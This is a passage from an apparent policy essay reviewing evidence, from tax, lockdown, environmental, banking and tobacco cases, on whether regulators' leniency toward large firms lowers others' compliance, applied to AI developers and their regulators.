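Some people may even have complied more after the Cummings affair. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, followed residents of ten cities and published early results on an LSE blog. The affair seemed to make people more cynical about the rules, but many were also angry with Cummings, and angrier people were more willing to follow the rules, as if he had shown them how not to behave. The researchers also found that people followed the rules largely because those around them did.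 These results are provisional, but they show how a scandal could damage trust and barely change average behavior, if cynicism makes some people careless and anger makes others more careful.

Lockdown rules also protected the people who followed them and their families, so someone who despised Cummings still had a reason to stay away from an elderly parent. A small business gains much less from labeling its deepfakes, so its compliance may depend more on goodwill toward the authorities.

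### Australians who defied the tax office

A regulator that has lost people's goodwill may be able to win some of it back. In the 1990s, about 42,000 Australians put money into schemes that promised large tax deductions. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office decided the schemes abused the system and demanded the money back, with interest and penalties. Three and a half years later, more than half of the investors had still not agreed to settle.

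Murphy (2004), in *Procedural justice and tax compliance*, interviewed 29 of these investors in and around the mining town of Kalgoorlie. Twenty-five said they had asked an accountant, a lawyer or another adviser whether the scheme was legitimate. They complained that the office's letters were threatening and hard to understand, and that it had waited years to act while interest built up. Many felt the office was calling them tax cheats. One said he now paid carpenters and plumbers in cash so they could avoid tax as well. Murphy found the first interviewees by asking community groups for investors who had been particularly vocal, so the interviewees were probably angrier than most investors.

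In February 2002 the office made a more respectful offer. It treated investors as possible victims of bad advice, explained the terms thoroughly and gave them two years to pay without interest. This time 87% accepted. Murphy credits the change in treatment, but the office had also dropped the penalties and past interest for investors who had been misled. One woman who had expected to owe about $10,000 was billed $40,000, much of it penalties and interest. The new offer greatly reduced bills like hers, and many people would have accepted it from an office they still hated. Fear may also have played a part, because the office told investors what a recent court case meant for them if they refused.

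Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016), in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, surveyed 359 tax offenders three times. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to comply later. Legitimacy accounted for part of this link and identity for a slightly larger part, while those who feared penalties more were slightly less likely to comply. This study avoids the problem of the discount, but it is one of the 64 studies described above, so it doesn't count as separate support for them. It also can't show that fair treatment caused the compliance, because people already inclined to pay may have had easier dealings with the tax office.

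The Australians were reacting to their own treatment, whereas favoritism toward an AI company mostly affects bystanders. In a 1996 experiment by Worsham, cited in Murphy (2004), people whom the tax authorities treated unfairly did not report more noncompliance, but people who learned that someone else had been treated unfairly did. This supports the idea that bystanders can react strongly, though these bystanders heard about a taxpayer who had been wronged, and they might not react the same way to learning that the authorities had spared someone.

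### AI users and professionals

Few AI safety laws apply to ordinary users, so for them these findings apply mainly to the terms of use that companies set. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer is breaking a company's rule, and might find that easier to justify after reading that the company itself escaped a penalty for hacking. Social media users are a closer comparison to AI users than taxpayers are, because they are also subject to rules that a company writes and enforces.

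Professionals have more legal duties. Someone at an advertising agency who leaves the label off a deepfake saves a little trouble and will probably never be caught, much like the Italians who lied about a die roll. If the Italian result is right, the people most likely to copy a large developer are those who feel close to it, such as employees of other technology companies. Even then, most people would not change their behavior, since cheating among the richer Italians rose by less than 10 percentage points.

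The Dallas experiment is a better guide to lawful ways of avoiding a duty. For example, a company that adapts another developer's model can keep its changes small enough to avoid a provider's duties under EU law. Its decision will probably depend on how much money this saves, whatever its staff think of OpenAI.

Professionals also act under instructions, unlike the taxpayers and homeowners in these studies. An employee whose manager checks every label will probably add them, even if the employee thinks the regulator is a fraud. If the manager doesn't care, the employee's own opinion of the rules matters more. A freelancer has no manager to check the labels, but also pays any fine personally. The poll tax and the Australian tax schemes suggest that defiance is most likely when people have to pay for something they don't think was wrong. A freelancer fined for a missing label the same week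 a regulator dropped a case against Google would have that kind of grievance, and other freelancers would probably hear about it.

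## Whether companies comply less when rivals escape penalties

Studies of taxpayers and people in lockdown are an imperfect guide to how OpenAI or Google would react if a regulator let a rival off. Studies of regulated companies are a better guide, but most compare companies whose managers have different opinions about fairness or the authorities. None of the main ones followed the same companies before and after a rival escaped a penalty.

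Makkai and Braithwaite questioned the directors of Australian nursing homes. Earnhart, Harrington and Glicksman studied American chemical plants in *The Effects of Enforcement on Corporate Environmental Performance* (2021). Rorie, Simpson and colleagues gave professionals imaginary cases of corporate offending in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*. For *Why Pay Our Fair Share?* (2020), Mason, Utke and Williams used World Bank surveys of businesses in developing countries.

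| Study | Sample | Measure of fairness | Measure of compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makkai and Braithwaite | 192 nursing homes, each inspected twice | Directors' views of the inspectors on six facets | Change in how many of 31 care standards the home met | Only one facet, control, predicted improvement |
| Earnhart and colleagues | Major plants among 267 that answered a survey | How fairly plants thought regulators treated them | Wastewater pollution relative to the plant's legal limit | Plants that saw more fairness usually complied less |
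| Rorie and colleagues | 717 professionals, who gave 879 usable answers about offending | How much people valued fair treatment, including consistency | Stated chance of breaking an environmental rule | Valuing consistency made no significant difference |
| Mason and colleagues | 7,347 survey responses from 37 countries | How much influence businesses thought various groups had over new laws | Share of sales that similar businesses hide from the tax authorities | More hidden sales where other domestic firms seemed influential |

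### Fair treatment and a company's own compliance

In 1987 the Australian government moved to take over nursing home inspections from the states. A team that included a trained nurse spent about six and a half hours in each home and rated it on standards for health care, privacy, safety and other matters. Most homes had a second inspection 18 to 20 months later. Makkai and Braithwaite then asked the directors who were still in charge what they thought of the inspectors.

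Control, the sense of having a say in the process and the decision, had a statistically significant link with improvement, even after the researchers accounted for fear of penalties and inspectors' praise of staff. Consistency and impartiality, the facets that favoritism breaches, had no significant link, and neither did a combined score for five of the facets. Each extra point on that 10-point score was associated with a home meeting about 0.15 more standards, but the plausible range is from 0.24 fewer to 0.54 more.

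Fear of penalties predicted compliance no better than the combined fairness score, but praise predicted it much better. Homes whose inspectors used praise one standard deviation more than average met about 1.5 more standards.

The result for consistency is fairly informative because directors disagreed, with about half saying the inspection teams were consistent and about a third saying they were not. When independent inspectors rated the same homes, their scores were almost identical. Many directors therefore saw inconsistency where there was little, but their homes complied about as well as the others.

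The result for impartiality is much less informative. About 84% of directors agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them, and hardly any disagreed, so the study had little chance of detecting harm from perceived bias. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that impartiality might matter more in an industry less satisfied with its regulator, and AI may be such an industry.

Even the finding about control is uncertain. Directors answered the questions after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. Directors with more say might also have talked the inspectors into higher ratings, though the close agreement between independent inspectors makes this less likely.

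Perceived fairness had a correlation of 0.54 with directors' satisfaction with the inspection program, but only 0.15 with their homes' results at the second inspection. A regulator could therefore lose managers' goodwill without seeing much change in compliance. Losing it might still do harm that compliance scores don't measure. Makkai and Braithwaite quote an American trade association director who said that owners who resent a fine take the money from food or medical supplies, not from profits. An AI developer that thought a fine was unfair could similarly pay it out of its safety research budget.

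Earnhart and colleagues found that American chemical plants that thought regulators were fair usually complied less well. Federal inspections and informal enforcement worked better at these plants, while state inspections and formal enforcement without a fine worked worse.

One possible explanation is that a plant is more likely to call a regulator fair if the regulator overlooks its problems. A developer whose problems the AI Office had overlooked would probably call it fair too. But opinions in the survey varied little. About 80% of the plants said their regulator always treated them fairly, 19% said it was sometimes fair and sometimes unfair, and none said it was always unfair. The average plant also released only about a quarter of the pollution its permit allowed, so the study mostly measured differences among plants that were well within the law.

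The survey question also concerned the plant's own treatment, so a manager who had no complaint about that could still believe that a competitor was treated more leniently.

### Imaginary offenses

Rorie and colleagues avoided some of these problems by writing the situations themselves. Between December 2008 and early 2009 they contacted people with environmental responsibilities at American organizations, about 12% of whom took part. Participants read about a manager who ignored a regulator's order, ignored the labeling rules for hazardous waste, or released a toxic substance into a waterway at levels far above the legal limit. They estimated the chance they would do the same. In about 38% of the answers, that chance was at least 10%.

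People who felt strongly that regulators should treat similar cases alike were no less willing to offend. This is weak evidence about the effect of favoritism, because someone can value consistency and believe that regulators already provide it. Most participants also valued consistency highly, and the average rating was above 8 out of 10.

The researchers ran a better test by randomly varying how the manager's company had responded to similar conduct. In some versions it had fired or reprimanded someone, and in others it had done nothing. Leniency toward a colleague did not make people significantly more willing to offend. When the offense was ignoring a regulator's order, people were more willing if the company had fired someone. Rorie and colleagues suggest that they may have been defying rules they considered too harsh, but the result could also be due to chance. The analysis used about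 200 complete answers and some 30 explanatory factors, and the researchers advise caution about it. The leniency also came from an employer, and people might react differently to a regulator's leniency toward a competitor.

An instruction from a supervisor had a clearer effect, making people more willing to offend. If AI companies work the same way, an engineer's opinion of the AI Office will often matter less than what their manager wants.

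Some evidence suggests that legitimacy affects compliance once a company is already dealing with a regulator. People who thought they should obey a law even when they disagreed with it were less likely to ignore a regulator's order, but no less likely to mislabel waste or release toxins. Large AI developers deal with the AI Office directly, while most businesses that label deepfakes will probably never hear from an inspector. On this evidence, a loss of legitimacy would affect compliance more among the large developers, although they also have the most lawyers to warn them about penalties.

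### Influence over the law

The complaint that AI companies write their own rules has a parallel in taxation. Mason and colleagues used surveys in which businesses rated how much various groups had influenced recent laws that affected the business, from 0 (no influence) to 4 (decisive influence). The businesses also estimated what share of its sales a typical firm in their line of work reported for tax. By these estimates, an average of about 22.5% of sales went unreported.

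When a business rated the influence of other domestic firms one point higher, its estimate of unreported sales was about 1.9 percentage points higher, or 8% of the average. Its own influence made no significant difference. The influence of foreign firms, foreign governments or development agencies also made no significant difference once the researchers considered all the groups together.

This fits a concern about fairness better than a calculation about penalties. If influence mattered because it protects a company from punishment, businesses with influence of their own should have evaded more. Mason and colleagues suggest, though they can't be sure, that businesses mind the influence of other domestic firms most because they see those firms as their closest competitors. By the same reasoning, a French start-up might resent Mistral's influence over the AI Act more than OpenAI's.

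The main weakness is the measure of evasion. The World Bank asked owners about a typical business so that they would not have to incriminate themselves. But a generally cynical owner may believe both that competitors control the law and that everyone cheats, without cheating more than other owners. Mason and colleagues point out that answers varied a lot within the same country and industry, which suggests to them that owners were describing their own businesses, but differences in cynicism would produce the same variation.

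Mason and colleagues also report that the link disappears in countries with effective governments, though their results do not fully support this. The link was not statistically significant in those countries, but neither was the difference between them and countries with less effective governments. All 37 countries were developing ones, so the study provides little evidence about how businesses would react in rich economies such as the European Union and the United States.

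### News of penalties on other companies

A company is more likely to hear that a regulator punished someone than that it decided not to. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, studied how companies respond to news of penalties. They chose eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in the second half of 2000. In one case, corroded pipes at a Kentucky chemical plant had released a cloud of acid that forced a thousand people to evacuate, and the company paid an $850,000 penalty. The researchers telephoned officials at 233 companies in the same industries.

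Of these companies, 89% could recall at least one recent fine on another company, but only 42% recognized the case the researchers had chosen from the company's own industry. About 63% said that news of a penalty had at some point led them to act. Most often they reviewed their environmental programs (57%), which is cheap, but 35% changed their monitoring and 32% installed new equipment.

The companies had only a vague knowledge of the fines others had received. The typical company could recall about eight fines nationwide over a year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of those willing to guess the fine in the case from their industry, about two thirds guessed roughly a tenth of the real amount. When they learned the real penalty, 85% thought it was reasonable, and most of the others thought it was too lenient.

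Each particular case a company could describe, up to two, multiplied its odds of having acted by about 2.7. Companies that saw a higher risk of being caught and fined were no more likely to have acted, so fear does not explain these reactions well.

Thornton and colleagues propose that news of penalties mainly reminds and reassures companies that already intend to comply. It reminds managers to check that employees are following the rules, and it reassures companies that compliance is not foolish. For example, a company that has spent $1 million on filters for its plant may worry that a competitor saved the money and can now charge less. If the competitor is fined $2 million, the filters look like a good decision.

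They cite Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% were caught and punished. In an industry of 100 companies, a regulator that ignored five cheats could end up with only 20 companies complying. This is conditional cooperation, as in the threshold model described earlier, except that the other companies watch the regulator as well as each other. Bowles's figures were an administrator's rule of thumb, and the survey did not test them.

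The researchers also didn't ask in the survey whether news of penalties was reassuring. They inferred it partly from the lack of a link with fear and partly from how harshly managers talked about offenders. The same evidence fits the idea that penalties serve as reminders, which has different implications for AI. If a fine on Google would only remind other developers to check their own procedures, letting Google off would mean one fewer reminder. But if developers are waiting for proof that cheats get caught, letting Google off could make them regret their own spending on safety.

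AI developers may also follow penalties against rivals more closely than these companies did. Thornton and colleagues checked press coverage of 40 of the agency's announcements and found that only ten were widely reported, so an electroplating company can easily miss a penalty on another electroplater. Anthropic would certainly hear about a case against OpenAI.

The age of the rules may matter too. By the time of the survey, American authorities had been seriously enforcing environmental law for more than 25 years, and many companies took enforcement for granted. AI oversight is still at an early stage, and Thornton and colleagues say that news of particular penalties may well have more effect early in a regulatory program.

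The same researchers also interviewed managers at 35 chemical and electroplating facilities (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005, *Motivating Management*). They concluded that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty. If that holds for AI, one unexplained exemption would do less damage than a general impression that nobody enforces the rules. The researchers also found that small and medium-sized companies worried much more about deterrence of any kind than large ones did.

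### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this line.

The clause has four conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "more protective".

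OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject safeguard recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The requirement to make any adjustment public is the most useful for outsiders, because it would give them something to check.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help people build biological weapons, with almost no safeguards against misuse. Anyone who wants that help can already get it from the rival, so OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards somewhat would add little risk. The worse the rival's conduct, the easier this argument is to make. If several developers had similar clauses, each could relax its safeguards a little and cite the previous developer as justification. Requiring each one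 to stay more protective than the worst offender would slow this process, but they could still end up only slightly more protective.

This is conditional cooperation, but it does not require favoritism, because the trigger is a rival's release of a dangerous system, whether or not a regulator has spared the rival. A regulator could still affect the outcome by quickly ordering the rival to withdraw its model, which would remove much of OpenAI's reason to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI would still have that reason if the regulator ignored the release, whatever the regulator's motive.

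The clause can't release OpenAI from a legal duty. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. In it, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The company has the most freedom to react to its rivals in those extra practices.

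California's approach could make this distinction less clear, because the state requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. If the framework a developer published under that law included a clause allowing it to relax a safeguard under certain conditions involving rivals, the developer could do so and argue that it was still following its framework. The state would then have to show that the developer had not met the clause's conditions.

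OpenAI's clause shows that the company is willing to make its safeguards depend on its rivals' conduct, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken a rule because it thought the authorities favored someone else.

### AI developers' compliance record

The break-ins of 2026 are the best-known failures of AI developers to control their models, but a lack of penalties for earlier break-ins probably didn't cause them. Google's break-in and the attack on Hugging Face both happened before the public knew of any such case that had gone unpunished. Resentment of a regulator could make a company spend less on containment, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. The inquiries described earlier have not yet determined whether the incidents breached AI safety law.

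Developers cite their rivals' conduct, but for other reasons. OpenAI mentioned other labs' problems to object to California's lawsuit, not to excuse its own break-ins. The companies' case for a joint slowdown rests on their fear of losing customers, a fear they would have even if every regulator were fair.

Statistics are unlikely to settle whether favoritism makes frontier developers comply less, because there are so few such developers. If two developers filed their incident reports late after the AI Office dropped a case against Google, the delays could easily be a coincidence. Internal messages would be better evidence, especially if they showed managers discussing Google's case before deciding to delay. Companies rarely publish such messages, but they sometimes have to hand them over in lawsuits.

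## Banks after the 2008 financial crisis

After the United States decided not to prosecute HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that a bank's size could make it hard to prosecute. Some internal messages about favoritism also became public. Such admissions and disclosures are rare, so banking is a good place to check whether perceived favoritism damages compliance or support for rules.

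### The HSBC settlement

In December 2012, HSBC admitted that it had broken American laws on money laundering and sanctions. From 2006 to 2010, its American subsidiary had too few people checking for money laundering, and for most of that time the subsidiary gave Mexico its lowest risk rating. The subsidiary failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, and drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. HSBC also moved about $660 million through American banks for customers in Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned countries, partly by deleting the countries' names from payment messages. Its head of compliance acknowledged in 2003 that this could lead to legal action, but HSBC continued for three more years.

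Prosecutors filed four felony charges against HSBC and suspended them under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets certain conditions for a fixed period. HSBC's agreement lasted five years and required an outside monitor. The bank forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, a total of about $1.92 billion. It also replaced almost all its senior managers and took back bonuses from some compliance officers. Prosecutors did not charge any of its employees.

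The House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) reconstructs the decision from Treasury emails. In September 2012, the Justice Department's money laundering section recommended asking HSBC for a guilty plea. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, then warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial "contagion". The next day, British regulators told American officials that even a threat to HSBC's US banking charter could cause a global financial disaster. In November, Holder attended a meeting with the bank's executives, and the department offered them the deferred prosecution agreement.

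The offer was supposedly "take-it-or-leave-it", but HSBC negotiated for another month and won changes. Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would have lost the whole year's bonus, but the final version said only that senior executives could lose it.

The staff worked for Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, and the full committee never adopted their findings, although no member dissented, according to Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*. The Justice Department gave them none of its records. The emails are therefore good evidence that officials worried about the financial system, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the matter. Osborne also complained of favoritism in the opposite direction, suggesting that American authorities demanded more from British banks than from comparable American ones.

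### Prosecutors' reasons and the critics' reply

In March 2013, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley cited HSBC and complained of a "too big to jail" mentality (American Banker, *Transcript*). Attorney General Eric Holder replied that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge could hurt the national or even the world economy. In May, he said that people had misconstrued this remark. *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on “Too Big To Jail”* (Breslow, 2013) quotes him as saying "Banks are not too big to jail" and promising to bring any case that the Justice Department could prove.

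The two statements are compatible, since a bank's size can make a prosecution harder without making it impossible. But the promise does little to explain the HSBC case, because the bank had admitted the facts.

Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, gave the main argument for leniency, which was that prosecuting a bank can harm innocent employees and other companies that deal with it. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after it was convicted in the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. A guilty plea by HSBC would also have forced a US regulator to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's charter. Even so, the Justice Department had little expert support for its fears about the economy. A Treasury official testified that the Treasury had been unable to offer any meaningful assessment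 of the likely impact.

The critics' best reply is that prosecutors could have charged people instead of the bank. The New York Times doubted that HSBC could have laundered so much money without anyone in authority making culpable decisions. Manhattan's district attorney, who took part in the settlement, said the sanctions violations had the "knowledge, approval, and encouragement of senior corporate managers". Charging those managers would not have threatened the bank's charter, but prosecutors would have needed to prove what each manager knew and intended, which is harder than getting an admission from a company.

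Later cases also weaken the argument that convicting a large bank would cause a financial disaster. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to sanctions violations in 2014, and four large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Barclays, pleaded guilty to rigging currency markets in 2015. No financial panic followed. However, regulators let these banks keep operating, so the cases don't show what would have happened if one had lost its charter.

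An AI regulator could face the same dilemma if it wanted to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had come to depend on. The developer's size would then protect it even if every official were impartial.

### Abacus Federal Savings Bank

In May 2012, just over six months before the HSBC settlement, Manhattan prosecutors indicted Abacus, a family-owned bank in New York's Chinatown. It had about $300 million in assets and was the 2,651st largest bank in the country, according to BC Law Magazine's *Scapegoats* (2018). The article is sympathetic to the owners, two of whose daughters had studied at BC Law. In 2009 the owners had discovered fraud in their loan department, fired a loan officer and reported the fraud to their regulator, as Taddonio (2017) recounts in *After the Crash, Big Banks Got Bailouts. Abacus Faced Charges*.

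Prosecutors alleged a much wider scheme. In *Abacus Bank and 19 Individuals Charged in Large-Scale Mortgage Fraud Conspiracy* (2012), the Manhattan District Attorney's Office accused staff of inflating borrowers' incomes and inventing job titles so that Abacus could sell the loans to Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company. The bank's lawyers answered that Fannie Mae had lost nothing. Of 3,000 loans Abacus sold to Fannie Mae in those years, only nine had defaulted.

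| | HSBC | Abacus |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged conduct | Money laundering failures and hidden payments for sanctioned countries | False documents in mortgage applications |
| Prosecutors' offer | Suspended charges and about $1.92 billion | A guilty plea to a felony and $6 million |
| Bank's response | Admitted the conduct | Denied the charges and went to trial |
| Employees charged | None | 19 former employees |
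| Outcome | No conviction | Acquittal on all counts in June 2015 |

HSBC and Abacus were accused of different crimes, and federal officials led the HSBC case while a local prosecutor brought the one against Abacus, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. The case against Abacus also had some basis. HousingWire reported that ten of the defendants pleaded guilty, and the jury deadlocked three times before acquitting the bank and two of its senior officers, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Jury Acquits Abacus on Mortgage Fraud Charges* (2015).

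Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, handled both cases. He indicted Abacus on 100 counts of falsifying business records, among other charges. In his office's *District Attorney Vance Announces $375 Million Settlement with HSBC Bank*, he announced that HSBC had admitted to falsifying the records of New York financial institutions, and he deferred its prosecution too. Vance therefore treated a small bank that denied wrongdoing more harshly than a very large one that admitted it. He said he had made such agreements with six banks in four years, so HSBC may have benefited from a general policy on sanctions cases.

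The large mortgage lenders are a better comparison for Abacus than HSBC is. American Banker's *How a community bank took the fall for the financial crisis* asks why officials spent five years on 30 Abacus mortgages and did not pursue banks that had made thousands of fraudulent loans. Those banks paid heavy fines but did not stand trial. But Abacus was the only American bank that prosecutors indicted over the mortgage collapse, so although its case shows how badly a small company can fare, it is not typical of small banks.

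Abacus also had innocent employees and customers. Its owners believed a guilty plea would close the bank, which lent to immigrants whom larger banks often turned away. The trial cost them $10 million in legal fees and perhaps another $10 million in lost business, together about 7% of the bank's assets. If prosecutors simply count the bystanders a conviction might hurt, they will always favor large companies.

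White-collar prosecutions were also becoming rarer overall. A Syracuse University analysis, reported by Common Dreams (2015), found that federal cases had fallen by more than 36% since the mid-1990s. Because the decline began long before the crisis, it can't be explained by favoritism toward the banks that caused it.

### Trust in banks and prosecutors

Since long before the crisis, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much confidence they have in various institutions. The table shows the share who had "a great deal" or "quite a lot", according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

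| June of | Banks | Criminal justice system |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 41% | 19% |
| 2009 | 22% | 28% |
| 2012 | 21% | 29% |
| 2013 | 26% | 28% |
| 2014 | 26% | 23% |
| 2020 | 38% | 24% |
| 2026 | 28% | 17% |

Confidence in banks fell by almost half between 2007 and 2009, before the public could have known how few bankers would face charges, so the crisis itself explains the fall much better than the lack of charges does. Confidence was lowest six months before the HSBC settlement and had risen slightly by June 2013, three months after Holder's remark.

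The second column matters more for legitimacy because it concerns the authorities. Confidence in the criminal justice system barely moved between June 2012 and June 2013. It fell five points in the following year, but so did confidence in several unrelated institutions, including public schools and television news. Banking is therefore an unlikely cause. The question also covers the whole system, from burglary trials to prisons, so it could easily miss anger about bankers.

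Another possibility is that people learned nothing new from the HSBC settlement. Rasmussen Reports (2012) found that 64% of Americans in May 2011, and 71% in May 2012, thought the government had not been aggressive enough in pursuing possible crimes by Wall Street bankers. Rasmussen Reports' *68% Say Government Not Tough Enough on Wall Street Crime* (2013) put the figure at 68% in October 2013. Most of the public already held this view before the settlement, and Holder's words did not measurably change it.

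Fewer people believed that the government favored the banks. In April 2013, 48% thought the government cared more about making Wall Street profitable than about making the financial system work for everyone, and 27% thought the reverse (Rasmussen Reports' *48% See Government As More Concerned With Making Wall Street Firms Profitable*). Some people evidently thought the authorities were too soft but did not think they served the banks.

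Anger about the lack of prosecutions was partly separate from anger about the bailouts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2013, 53% said too few bankers had faced prosecution, while 44% said the government should not have bailed out financial institutions (VCPost's *Anti-Wall Street sentiment persists* (2013)). So at least 9% of respondents wanted more prosecutions but did not oppose the bailouts. The true share could be far higher, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

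Resentment over people's own losses is harder to separate from resentment over unequal treatment, because someone who had lost a job might resent bankers whether or not any of them went to prison. That same month, Pew Research Center (2013) found that 54% of Americans thought household incomes had hardly recovered from the recession, while most thought the stock market had recovered at least partly. In September 2009, 56% of respondents had already told Ipsos that bankers had come through the crisis better than other people.

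In 2018, 72% of British adults still thought banks should have faced more severe penalties for their part in the crisis, according to a YouGov survey for the campaign group Positive Money. A Gallup commentary argues that the public never got the closure that prison sentences had brought after earlier corporate scandals such as Enron. That may be true of the public's mood, but confidence in American banks reached 38% in 2020 without such sentences. Its later fall is hard to blame on leniency after 2008, since Americans now have little confidence in most institutions. Average confidence across 14 institutions is 27%, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*.

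### Demand for stricter rules

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. It tightened the supervision of large banks, created a consumer protection agency and restricted banks from trading for their own profit. The act is often treated as a response to public anger, which at the time was about bailouts, bonuses and lost jobs. In a Harris poll taken after the bailouts, 82% of Americans wanted tougher regulation of Wall Street, International Business Times reported. Because the act passed more than two years before the HSBC settlement, it is poor evidence that lenient prosecutors can lead to stricter rules, though it is good evidence that a disaster can.

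Polls taken after the settlement are more relevant. Support for stronger financial rules and enforcement was 77% in 2011, 73% in 2012 and 83% in July 2013, according to ThinkAdvisor (2013). The ten-point rise from 2012 to 2013 fits the theory that distrust increases demand for regulation. However, an advocacy group for financial reform paid for the poll, and few people would have chosen the alternative answer, which was that the financial world had changed its ways and needed no further reform.

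In May 2012, 53% of Americans said the government was doing a poor job of monitoring banks, but only 36% wanted more regulation of the financial industry (Rasmussen Reports' *36% Support More Government Regulation of Financial Industry*). In another poll that month, 71% wanted a more aggressive pursuit of Wall Street crime. If both samples were representative, at least about half of those who wanted tougher prosecution did not want more regulation. People who see the powerful escape the law may just want it enforced. Polls on AI that ask only about new rules would miss this preference.

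Opinion also split by party. In a November 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of Republicans thought financial regulation had gone too far, while 62% of Democrats thought it had not gone far enough. The public was still divided in 2017, when Republicans in Congress began to loosen the rules (Pew Research Center, *Public remains divided over role of government in financial regulation*, 2017). A 2018 law raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The largest banks stayed under the stricter rules, so medium-sized banks benefited most.

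Meeks (2018) warned in *Ten years from the crash* that memories of the crisis were fading while many American bankers wanted less regulation. Even short-lived anger can lead to a law, but the industry will probably still be contesting that law after the anger has faded.

### The conduct of other banks

Some large banks that had avoided prosecution later faced action over other misconduct. The Swiss bank UBS signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2012 over the rigging of interest rates. In 2015 the Justice Department canceled it because of misconduct in currency trading, some of which took place after the signing, and UBS pleaded guilty. HSBC, which had made a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012, made a second in 2018 over currency trading, but that misconduct dated from 2010 and 2011, so the earlier leniency can't have encouraged it.

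Even the UBS case provides little evidence about perceived favoritism. A bank that reoffends after a mild penalty may have learned that penalties are mild, as Becker would expect. Tyler's and Levi's theories are about the banks that received no favors and might have stopped cooperating as a result.

Those banks may not have seen any leniency. In a November 2013 poll of 750 analysts, traders, bankers and other Bloomberg customers, 31% said regulators' fines against banks were too small to change bad behavior, while 38% called the settlements excessive and politically motivated, according to VCPost's *Poll reveals 31% of investors say fines against banks not enough* (2013). A month earlier, 68% of the public had said the government was too soft. A penalty that outsiders regard as a favor can look like persecution to the industry that has to comply.

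Richard Brown, the district attorney of Queens, hoped that the HSBC settlement had caught the attention of "every other major financial institution". Other banks might have hired more compliance staff to avoid a record fine, or become less careful because nobody had gone to prison. Neither the congressional staff nor the pollsters measured which happened.

Researchers could compare small banks' records from before and after 2012, such as how many required suspicious-transaction reports they filed late. Small banks had learned from the Abacus case that prosecutors might indict them, and from the HSBC case that a very large bank could avoid a trial. Fear of indictment should have made them more careful, while resentment at the unequal treatment should have made them less careful. If their records hardly changed, the two reactions might have canceled out, so researchers would also need to ask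 compliance officers what they thought of the two cases.

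## Tobacco companies and their regulators

The American tobacco market is a more direct test than the HSBC case, where nobody measured whether small banks became less careful after HSBC avoided a trial. Tobacco companies in the United States break the rules on a huge scale, and small manufacturers have complained for years that those rules protect the largest companies. There is strong evidence that the largest companies shaped the rules, but little evidence that resentment of this led others to break them.

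### The 1998 settlement

In November 1998, the four largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states that wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies accepted limits on advertising and promised to pay the states every year, forever. In 2003, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General put the total at about $206 billion through 2025. The payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so the states receive less money when smoking declines.

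Companies that did not join had no payments to make, so they could charge less. The NPM Adjustment arbitration panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023) explains that each state responded by passing an escrow law, which makes such a company deposit money for every cigarette it sells in the state. The company gets the money back after 25 years, unless the state needs it to cover a judgment or settlement first.

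The settlement included a model text for these laws, so the largest tobacco companies agreed with the states on a law for their competitors while settling claims about their own conduct. The states reasoned that a small company could otherwise make a quick profit and disappear before anyone could sue it. A new manufacturer could object that it had to set money aside for wrongs that nobody had accused it of.

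The states also had a financial reason to enforce the escrow laws. If the participating companies lost more than two percentage points of market share, and economic consultants found that the settlement was a significant cause, they could reduce their payments to the states. A state that had diligently enforced its escrow law kept its full payment, and the other states bore its share of the cut. For example, ten states might each expect $100 million before a total cut of $60 million. If none had enforced its law, each would lose $6 million, but if nine had, the tenth would lose the whole $60 million. At a 1999 hearing of the North Dakota Legislature, the state's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, warned that without the law the payments it received "could go down to zero".

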